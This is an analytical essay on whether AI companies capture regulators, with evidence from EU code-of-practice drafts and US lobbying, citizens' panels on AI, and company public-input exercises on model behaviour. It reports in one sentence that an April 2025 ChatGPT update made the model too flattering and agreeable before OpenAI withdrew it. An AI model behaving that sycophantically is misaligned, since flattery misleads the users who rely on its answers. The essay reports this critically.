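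A rule that benefits companies therefore proves little about capture. Officials may have made a mistake, or the rule may serve both companies and the public. In his chapter of the same book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter adds that officials may be representing firms as they would anyone else with a stake in the rule.

Proof that an industry intended to influence its regulator does not show that it succeeded, either. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the first federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the regulator satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the regulator, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records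 only the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome.

The first part of the test is the hardest, because people disagree about what the public interest is. In a ProMarket post, Carpenter suggests using the aims that legislators wrote into the law as the standard, and asking whether the industry pulled policy away from them. That works fairly well in Europe, where the AI Act states its aims, but it helps much less in the United States, where Congress has passed no comparable law.

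Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence makes a rule worse but the public is still better off than with no rule, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or replace it. They complain that people who allege capture often go straight to calling for abolition. Dickinson (2026) comes close to this in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that the largest technology firms are likely to shape any law written specially for AI, so lawmakers should mostly rely on old, general law, such as the rules on fraud and on compensation for harm. By Carpenter and Moss's test, he would need to show that a particular AI law had become worse than none.

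### Counting channels, tactics and citations

Studies of the AI industry's influence mostly document what companies do, and much less how it affects the rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

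Experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which questions officials take up, in 15 of the interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics and think tanks in 10, and management of the information that reaches officials in nine. Influence through the media and officials' deference to high-status people each came up in seven. The interviewer had shown the experts a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some of these answers.

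Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about how much influence it had. They also disagreed about the public interest, proposing 14 different goals for regulation, of which only the prevention of harm came up in more than seven interviews. Most feared that companies would secure weak rules or none. This fear differs from Dickinson's, and from the classic theory of capture, in which established firms welcome strict rules because they keep out smaller rivals.

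Birhane and colleagues, whose paper supplied the case of Cédric O, tried to map the tactics more systematically. They sorted them into 27 mechanisms under five headings: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Companies and officials most often justified them by arguing that regulation stifles innovation or that it is red tape.

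Birhane and colleagues state that their study does not try to measure how much capture occurs, so the figure of 249 is not an estimate of it. They also state that the study cannot link the mechanisms to what regulators eventually did. The count also depends on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles that team members chose from their own reading, but in 3% of the other 75, which were Reuters reports published around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

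The coding was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no mechanism in common, and they settled the differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms also fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition. A company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule without changing it, and a government that repeats the industry's arguments may have come to believe them without any pressure. The study is most useful as a checklist for investigators, and is a poor basis for claims such as that AI regulation is more captured than banking.

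Influence over how people understand AI is even harder to prove. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines testimony from six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 for assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. If everyone in a hearing assumes that AI will arrive whatever Congress does, companies do not need to ask for anything. But senators may have held such an assumption before any executive spoke to them, and transcripts cannot show where they got it.

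Written comments leave a better record. American agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before finishing it. One theory, called information capture, is that companies gain control of this process by sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can match or check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this theory on 40 federal calls for comment about AI. They analysed 2,664 comments, 709 of them from companies, and extracted every source cited.

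Companies cited fewer sources than almost every other type of commenter. Comparing comments of the same length, Tran and colleagues found that universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. University comments cited roughly eight times as many research articles as company comments. Companies relied mostly on websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. About half of the company comments cited the company's own work, but that was not unusual. Across all commenters, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of self-citation, and 13 of them were civil society groups.

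For these reasons, Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone allow companies to capture regulators. They add that industry has far greater advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They had no outcomes to examine, since many of the 40 calls never led to a regulation. A company that can contact an agency directly has little need to cite sources in its comments, so sparse citations are weak evidence that it lacks influence.

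The study also leaves out most of the people who wrote to their government about AI. The researchers removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three-quarters of all they had collected, and individuals had written 8,327 of these. They also removed copies of campaign letters, including one in which artists complained that AI companies had used their work without consent or payment. Excluding short comments is reasonable in a study of evidence, since few of them cite any.

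### The European code, draft by draft

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test, because outsiders can compare successive drafts with what companies asked for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the code mattered so much because the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which were added late, left developers' duties vague, and the standards bodies were too slow to supply the details.

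Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, with about 1,000 people and organisations taking part. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025.

The most detailed criticism of the process is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The companies that build the models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, while some 350 other organisations, including rights groups, publishers and smaller European firms, mostly attended large online meetings where they had to submit questions beforehand and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google complained to the Commission, correctly, that the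 other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers.

Companies seem to have used this access to influence the rules on discrimination. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on an early list of "systemic risks" that developers of the most powerful models would have to assess. Google and Microsoft each sent EU member states a paper arguing that assessing it should become optional, and the two papers used identical wording. In the third draft, the experts moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration".

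This case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The AI Act can serve as the measure of the public interest, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. The draft moved away from protecting those rights, in the direction two companies had requested in writing. The evidence that these requests caused the change is weaker. The experts gave a different reason, which Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* summarises. They argued that a developer cannot foresee everything its customers will do with a general-purpose model, so the firms that build products on it should be responsible for such harms. That argument is reasonable, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, large technology companies had been making it for years.

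The final code kept discrimination off its core list of four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies seem to have influenced the rules here, and this may well be a case of weak capture. Confirming that would require the drafters' own records of why they changed their minds.

The copyright rules, by contrast, became weaker during drafting and then partly stronger again in the final code. Companies objected strongly to the early drafts, which would have made them check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts" to get information about this, and softened the duty to stop models from reproducing protected work. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its code of practice for general purpose AI* reports that the final code replaced "reasonable efforts" to prevent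 copying with a duty to put technical safeguards in place, and widened the ban on getting round barriers such as paywalls.

The shift partly reversed within four months, so it is hard to call consistent. The reversal may have happened because copyright holders are themselves an organised interest, with lawyers and something to sell, unlike people who might be refused a loan because of a biased model.

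Companies also threatened not to sign the code, which was voluntary. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue in an opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had come to measure success by big companies' signatures, which gave those companies leverage. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before there was a final text. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati also say that a few American companies saw the latest version when other participants could not. They point out that the Commission could legally have made the code the official way to assess compliance even if no company signed, so any weakness in its bargaining position was partly its own choice.

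Industry lobbying may not have been the only influence on the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the American government wrote to the Commission calling the code too burdensome. If the Commission wanted a softer code to avoid a trade dispute, pressure from Washington may have had more effect than the lobbying papers. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that two campaign groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory, planned to complain to the EU's Ombudsman about the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which would have given them some chance to tilt the process. No one has shown that they did, and a professor of public management told the campaigners that such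 ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

Industry was unhappy to the end, and after the third draft Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* still warned of "regulatory overreach". In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. Complaints from both sides do not prove that the code was balanced, since companies have good reason to complain about any rule that binds them.

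### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The EU then amended the Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the duties now start in August 2028.

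Businesses had called on the Commission to simplify the Act, and Birhane and colleagues cite reports that it adopted this demand uncritically. It is harder to show that the demand caused the delay, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a key factor, citing the amendment's own preamble. The Commission also had its own agenda. EPRS (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Commission's turn towards cutting red tape after a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi on Europe's lagging competitiveness.

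All three explanations predict the same delay, so the delay is not evidence for one over the others. Company staff sit on the committees that write the standards, and someone might suspect them of deliberately slowing the work. Evidence for that would have to come from the committees' drafts and minutes.

It is also unclear whether the delay harmed the public. A job applicant whom biased software rejects in early 2027 has lost a protection, but it might not have helped her much, because nobody yet knows how to carry out the duty behind it. The amendment also tightened the Act by banning, from 2 December 2026, apps that make fake nude images of real people. The delay is therefore consistent with capture, but the evidence for capture is weaker than it is for the discrimination clause.

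### Money, elections and a leaked bill

In the United States, companies' lobbying on AI is easier to document than its results. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI issues rose by 120% in 2023, with industry employing 85% of them. The count shows that industry put far more effort into lobbying than other groups did, but it cannot show what the lobbyists achieved, because a company may hire more of them when it expects to lose.

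Industry's efforts to influence the rules are especially clear in elections. Before the 2026 midterms, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg backed new super PACs, campaign groups that may spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Birhane and colleagues report pledges of tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies".

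According to an analysis in the newsletter Transformer after the November 2026 vote, the campaign groups then did poorly, while groups campaigning for AI safety did well. Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature. It also thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the campaign groups' defeat probably did not reflect a public judgment of the industry.

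Industry spending that fails to sway an election is not capture, but such money can also influence legislation in a way that election results don't show, as when a member of Congress quietly drops a bill to avoid becoming a target.

The most direct evidence of a company trying to write the law is a leaked AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, safety advocates disliked that the bill would not require the people who evaluate models to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Critics called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic answered that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that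 wording.

Drafting a bill is a normal form of lobbying, and unions and campaign groups do it too. A company that proposes limits on its own industry also differs from one that opposes every limit. But the episode shows how much outside criticism depends on access to drafts. Critics could object to the clause on state laws only because someone had leaked it, and Anthropic promised to rewrite it within days. European rights groups could at least criticise published drafts of the code, though they saw them later than the companies did.

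The bill cannot count as capture, because Congress has not passed it. If something like it became law, it would be hard to decide what to compare it with. A court's power to stop a dangerous model might be a gain for the public compared with having no federal law on frontier AI, and the company's influence would then be weak capture at most. But the same text could look like a loss compared with the stricter bill that Congress already had, or with the state laws it would override.

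## Whether ordinary people can judge questions about advanced AI

Companies influence AI rules partly because they know more about AI than the officials who write the rules. Most people know less than those officials, so a panel of citizens chosen by lot might be even easier to mislead, or might misunderstand the question.

Citizens are competent to judge these questions if they understand specialists' estimate of the risk well enough to decide how much risk to accept, and can give reasons that people who disagree could follow. They don't need to be able to test a model for dangerous capabilities, which would remain a job for specialists.

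### How researchers measure competence

The simplest measure is whether panel members know more at the end than at the start, ideally on a test with right answers. Researchers can also check whether people who change their minds can say what persuaded them, and whether they admit that the option they prefer has drawbacks. If the verdict is sound, a similar group given different briefings should reach much the same conclusion. Officials should also be able to act on the recommendations without guessing what they mean.

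Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, turned the OECD's criteria for good deliberation into a checklist of 77 items. They tried it on a citizens' jury about AI in health care that they had run in Australia in 2023. They surveyed the jurors at three points, read transcripts of more than 30 hours of discussion and reviewed the planning documents. They judged that the jury met 67 of the items. Jurors gave reasons, weighed trade-offs and referred to the evidence. The share who called themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%.

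These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. Three of the four people who filled in the checklist had helped to run the jury. Jurors rated their own knowledge, and people who have just spent at least 24 hours on a subject will probably feel informed even if they could not pass a test on it. The recordings also could not show whether all the jurors used the evidence or only some.

### What the panels did

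Meta has held forums about its own products, and universities and non-profits have run several panels on AI. Most accounts of these panels come from their organisers. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, held with the University of Geneva. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the American assembly that Zhang led. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports on the panel that Connected by Data ran in England during the Bletchley summit.

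Health care has had the most juries on AI. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) contains an Australian jury's recommendations, and *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare* (Saintraint, 2025) describes an Irish jury. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) covers two British juries that also considered hiring and criminal justice.

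| Panel | Members | Time | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40, by weighted lottery from 177 volunteers | Four days | AI in general; members chose the issues | 20 proposals |
| United States, 2023 | 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states | Eight days, by video | AI that uses search histories, health records, face images or administrative data | Shared views on harm and responsibility |
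| England, 2023 | People from across the country | One week | AI, alongside the Bletchley summit | Recommendations, beginning with a global governing body |
| Australia, 2023 | 30, by lottery from 109 eligible volunteers | 18 days, mostly online | When, if ever, AI should detect or diagnose disease | 15 recommendations |
| Manchester and Coventry, 2019 | Two juries of 18, from 451 applicants | Five days each | Whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate | Votes on four scenarios |
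| Ireland, 2024 | 24 | 12 weeks | AI in health care | 25 recommendations |

The British juries give the clearest evidence on trade-offs because the organisers made jurors choose between three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions. The second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, saying that nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out.

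For sifting job applications, 20 jurors preferred the middle system. In the criminal justice scenario, the fully explained system got the most votes, with 15. Jurors wanted explanations there so that people could learn from a decision and humans could spot bias. This looks like considered judgement, and van der Veer and colleagues point out that it differs from what professionals often assume about patients. However, the organisers had set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, and choices between real systems are seldom so clear.

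Because the two juries followed the same programme, they also offer a rare check on whether such verdicts are stable. They voted much alike on three scenarios but differed on hiring, where the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the middle one. If only the Coventry jury had met, its verdict would have looked like a clear public preference, but with 18 people the result can depend on who takes part.

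The Australian jury's general attitude has held up better. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues used dialogue groups instead of a jury, and participants again supported AI in health care on conditions such as adequate controls and leaving decisions with health professionals. Much the same research team ran both studies, so a replication by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

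### What they asked for, and what nobody asked them

Panels in different countries made a similar demand for a public authority over AI that companies do not control. The Australian jurors wanted an independently governed charter for AI in health care. The Swiss members proposed a federal office for AI and an independent body to audit it, and the English panel wanted a global body that included citizens. In the American assembly, most members wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable when AI causes harm. Many experts also want independent checks, though Ball and the White House Accord would leave much of the checking to private auditors.

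The Swiss members went well beyond the usual expert agenda. They proposed a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting in person. These ideas would not fit in the *International AI Safety Report*, but they follow from the members' view that an "all-AI" world is undesirable.

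Expert bodies pay much more attention to catastrophe. *AI Safety* (2024), a set of findings on the US government's AI website, discusses the danger that people will use AI to create chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The Swiss proposals directly address only one of the four core risks in the EU's code of practice, cyberattacks, through a federal task force on cybercrime.

Before the assembly, the organisers surveyed 734 residents, and 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59% who were as concerned about jobs. The members included jobs among their five issues but not loss of control, although their preamble asks for limits on autonomous decisions by AI. They chose the issues themselves, but the briefings may have made loss of control less prominent. The opening talk covered the history of AI, how it works, the resources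 it needs and Swiss initiatives.

The American assembly used "high-risk" AI to mean systems such as face recognition, and the health juries mostly discussed diagnosis. The English panel probably came closest to discussing frontier AI, since its members followed the Bletchley summit while they deliberated. More recently, about 150 randomly chosen Europeans discussed AI on a three-month panel, The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports, but the panel also covered many other subjects, including media literacy and crisis preparedness.

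None of these organisers asked members how much risk of a biological attack to accept in return for faster medical research, or when officials should hold back a finished model. The panels are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can judge uses of AI they can picture, such as reading scans or screening job applications. Any claim that they could do as well on frontier risks is an inference. Those risks are harder to judge, because experts disagree widely about the probabilities and hardly anyone has experienced the harm.

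### Who picks the experts

A panel depends on what its organisers show it, and some organisers have a stake in the subject. The EPFL AI Center helped fund the Swiss assembly, and the center's Marcel Salathé gave the opening presentation and spoke again the next day. Two members of parliament and Olga Baranova of CH++ also spoke to the assembly. One of the assembly's proposals is to provide lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL given as an example of where the money should go.

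The members may have favoured public research from the start, since 57% in the survey beforehand trusted universities and research institutes to handle AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could only judge what they were shown, and would not have noticed the absence of a critic they had never heard of.

The Australian jury had a similar weakness. Its four expert speakers, including one on the benefits of AI and another on its harms, co-wrote the paper reporting its recommendations. Frost and colleagues admit that nobody told the jurors who had chosen the evidence, and that those who chose it did not publicly declare their conflicts of interest. The British organisers took more precautions. Three independent reviewers checked the materials for bias towards accuracy or explanation, and some witnesses openly argued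 for one side. The people who designed the juries did not help analyse the jurors' reasons.

### Who says yes

The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 people, and 177 (2.5%) offered to attend all four days. Of these volunteers, 49.2% had a university-level education, compared with 44.0% of everyone who answered the survey, and 6.8% were on the political right, compared with 11.2%. The weighted lottery then reduced graduates to 37.5% of the assembly and increased people on the right to 8.1%.

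That comparison starts with the 734 people who replied, so it misses how they differed from the roughly 6,300 who did not. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI. In Australia, only 1.8% of invited households produced an eligible volunteer. The British juries recruited mainly through a job website, but their organisers also tried to match the public's opinions. About 64% of jurors were uncomfortable with fully automated decisions, the same share as in a national survey of 2,074 adults.

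Quotas and matching can make a panel look and think more like the public, but they do less to answer doubts about whether ordinary people are competent to judge AI. These panels show what people can do when they are willing to spend days learning about it. Those who turned down the invitation might have found the briefings much harder, or they might have had to work that weekend.

### Vague wishes and old questions

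Some recommendations would leave officials to work out most of the details. The Swiss levy would fall on providers that cause lasting job losses "because of AI", but the proposal doesn't explain how to show that AI was the cause. The Australian jury was asked about diagnosis, but many of its answers concerned health AI in general. Nearly a third of the jurors said they had too little time, and Frost and colleagues think a narrower question might have helped. The British juries produced precise results because they voted on specific options. Experts can be vague too, and some companies' safety frameworks promise only that they "may consider" pausing development.

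A verdict can also go out of date. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on proposals in Colorado's AI Act, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The state has since repealed and replaced the law. The technology in the British scenarios is also dated, but the jurors' view that an explanation matters more in criminal justice than in a hospital still makes sense. Judgements about values seem to last longer than judgements about particular laws or products, though they can still become irrelevant, for instance if a new system is both the most accurate and the easiest to explain.

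### Learning or persuasion

When panel members change their views, they may have learned something, or the speakers may just have persuaded them. Researchers can separate the panel's effect from that of the news by randomly choosing some volunteers to deliberate and only surveying the rest. But an effective propaganda session would shift views relative to this control group too, so the study also needs to compare groups given different briefings.

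Suppose 40% of volunteers initially want officials to delay a powerful model, and the control group stays at 40%. A panel that hears experts chosen by AI companies ends at 30%, while one that hears experts chosen by the companies' critics ends at 60%. The 30-point gap would measure how much the choice of experts matters. If both panels had ended near 55%, learning would better explain the shift, especially if members also did well on a factual test that included facts inconvenient for their own speakers.

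In a controlled experiment by Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and others, participants became more supportive of using AI in decisions after learning about specific cases, according to a summary on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. The Stanford poll on the Colorado law also used control groups. The Swiss and Australian panels became more favourable to AI too, but neither had a control group.

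Views moved the other way at a Harvard book talk on the danger that AI could pose to human existence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the talk, which included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if developers went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The views of people who knew least beforehand shifted most. The researchers interpret the results as people updating their beliefs, but persuasion would produce the same pattern. The opposite shifts make it worth testing whether audiences simply follow the speaker, but they don't prove it, because someone can consistently welcome AI in hospitals and fear it in general.

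*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave participants briefing packets that differed in how far they described AI in human terms, and surveyed them before and after on subjects including loss of human control. It also used an AI model to check whether participants' own writing described AI in this way. A second experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), tested an AI tool that helps people reflect on their opinions. Participants turned against facial recognition whether or not they had used the tool. This suggests that the tool did not steer them, but it does not explain the shift.

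None of these studies had rival experts brief separate, comparable groups. Doing so need not be much harder than organising an ordinary assembly, though it would cost more. The Swiss organisers had 177 volunteers for 40 seats, enough for a second assembly with different speakers and a control group of more than 90.

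## Whether companies change their AI systems after asking the public

A public panel's recommendations on AI have an effect only if someone acts on them, and companies can do so without waiting for a parliament. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all asked members of the public how their products should behave. The effects that outsiders can trace are small: one principle in the training of a Claude model and some clearer wording in OpenAI's Model Spec. Public input made a difference only if a company did something it would not have done anyway, so the proposals that companies rejected matter as much as the ones they adopted.

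### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the developer writes a list of principles known as the constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the developer uses those choices to adjust the system. Whoever writes the principles therefore has some control over how the system behaves.

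In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write principles for training a language model. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 about four in ten Americans had not heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed a large group with different views.

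Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation to participants, which read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, which Taiwan had already used for large consultations and which lets people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add statements for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with and required people to vote at least 30 times before adding their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, on the grounds that a chatbot could not do so.

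Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with each statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. Suppose one group is four times as large as the other. A statement supported by 98% of the large group and 60% of the small one has about 90% support overall, but scores only 0.59. A statement with 90% and 85% support has slightly less support overall, 89%, but scores 0.77. The lowest score in the constitution was 0.723, so only the second statement would have been included. The method protects a minority that Polis can detect, but not people whose disagreement cuts across the two groups.

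The researchers based that cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas. They took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, because they feared that a very different length might disrupt the training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

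The public's and the company's versions shared roughly half their concepts. Americans put more weight on impartial answers that cover all sides of a question, and on making the system usable for people with disabilities. They also tended to describe what the AI should do, while the company's list focused more on what it should avoid. Most statements were not very divisive, although people who agree that "The AI should be unbiased" may still disagree about which answers are biased. Participants never had to rank the principles or settle conflicts between them, and they could not discuss them with one another.

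### What the public's model did differently

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. In a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including age, race, religion and disability.

Human raters found the two models equally helpful but slightly preferred the company's model on harmlessness. The gap was 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, and was barely statistically significant. The models also differed in how they answered. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the company's model declined to answer.

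Landemore takes the lower bias as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. She may be right, but the two constitutions differed in more than who wrote them. The researchers had removed repetition from the public's list, while the company's used the word "harmless" six times, and the public's list was worded more positively. Company staff might have achieved some of the same improvement by editing their own list. Because only one model was trained on each constitution, some of the smaller differences could also be due to chance variation between training runs.

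However, on a set of questions drawn from opinion polls, the public's model gave answers that were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give a political opinion. People who ask for impartiality might well want that, even if it makes the model's answers less like their own.

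Anthropic did not release the research model it trained on the public's constitution. But Ovadya and colleagues report that the company used one clause from that constitution to train a model it did release. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 3 models describes the addition as a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. The exercise therefore changed a product by one principle from a list of 95 ideas.

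### OpenAI's survey and the answers it turned down

OpenAI began by funding outside teams to experiment with democratic processes for governing AI behaviour, as its *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes. Nearly 1,000 teams applied to the programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, and OpenAI chose ten. The teams were building prototypes, so the panels they convened had no authority over ChatGPT. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

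OpenAI then ran its own pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That August it ran a fuller exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), with about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants were not asked to read the Spec, but each ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings.

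The Spec does not rank answers, so to compare it with these rankings, OpenAI had one of its models read the Spec and rank the same answers. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, while random ordering would match a person's ranking of any two answers half the time. OpenAI also admits that the model had learned from data on human preferences before it read the Spec, so some of the 80% may reflect how much the model resembles people rather than how well the Spec matches their views. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

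OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed amendments and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments by hand, which caught preferences the automated method missed, such as how people wanted the AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the drafts reflected what they meant.

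One surviving amendment concerns political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the results, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one allows political content written for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group. The amendment clarifies the rule but hardly changes what ChatGPT may do.

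LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists two requests that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write political content tailored to particular people, and OpenAI refused because of the danger of targeting individual voters on a huge scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already been inclined to allow this, but said it needed more research and better safeguards first.

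In both cases the public was more permissive than the company, contrary to the common view that cautious citizens would restrain reckless firms. The company's refusal on political targeting seems right, because someone ranking four answers on a screen has little reason to think about how a million such messages would affect an election.

After the erotica request, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow erotica for adults. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Altman had to defend the decision against a public outcry. The survey should not be credited with the change, since the company had leaned that way beforehand. But the episode does show that a quick ranking settles little. OpenAI had used erotica as an example of a subject that participants judged without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence,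 the kinds of concerns that would have come up in a longer discussion.

OpenAI has responded faster to unsolicited complaints than to its own surveys. In April 2025, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

### Meta's forums and the shared forum on agents

Meta has consulted the largest groups and given them the most time to talk. Its first Community Forum, in 2022, was about bullying and harassment in virtual reality and drew nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, according to Landemore. Two forums on generative AI followed in 2023 and 2024, covering topics such as whether chatbots should be open with users about what they are, how they should handle cultural differences, and how long companies may keep people's data. Landemore says each drew more than 1,000 people, while Siu (2025), in *Let the Public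 Govern AI*, counts 1,500 across the two, from six countries including Brazil, Germany and India.

Siu is associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs the forums with Meta. The forums work much like deliberative polls, which require much more of participants than voting on statements or ranking answers. Siu says the recurring view was that people accept many uses of chatbots as long as companies properly inform them.

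That finding is hard to trace to a change in a product. A company could satisfy it with a notice that the user is talking to a machine, but the EU's AI Act requires such notices anyway, so a new label on a Meta chatbot would not show that the forums had worked. Ovadya and colleagues say that the forums inform Meta's policies and product decisions, which describes the forums' purpose without identifying anything they changed. Neither Siu nor Landemore credits them with a particular change. Both were writing short opinion pieces that urged companies to do more, so the omission proves little. Still, Siu had good reason to mention a success, since she was writing three years after the first forum and opened with press reports about Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which she treats as a reminder that a small group still settles such matters behind closed doors.

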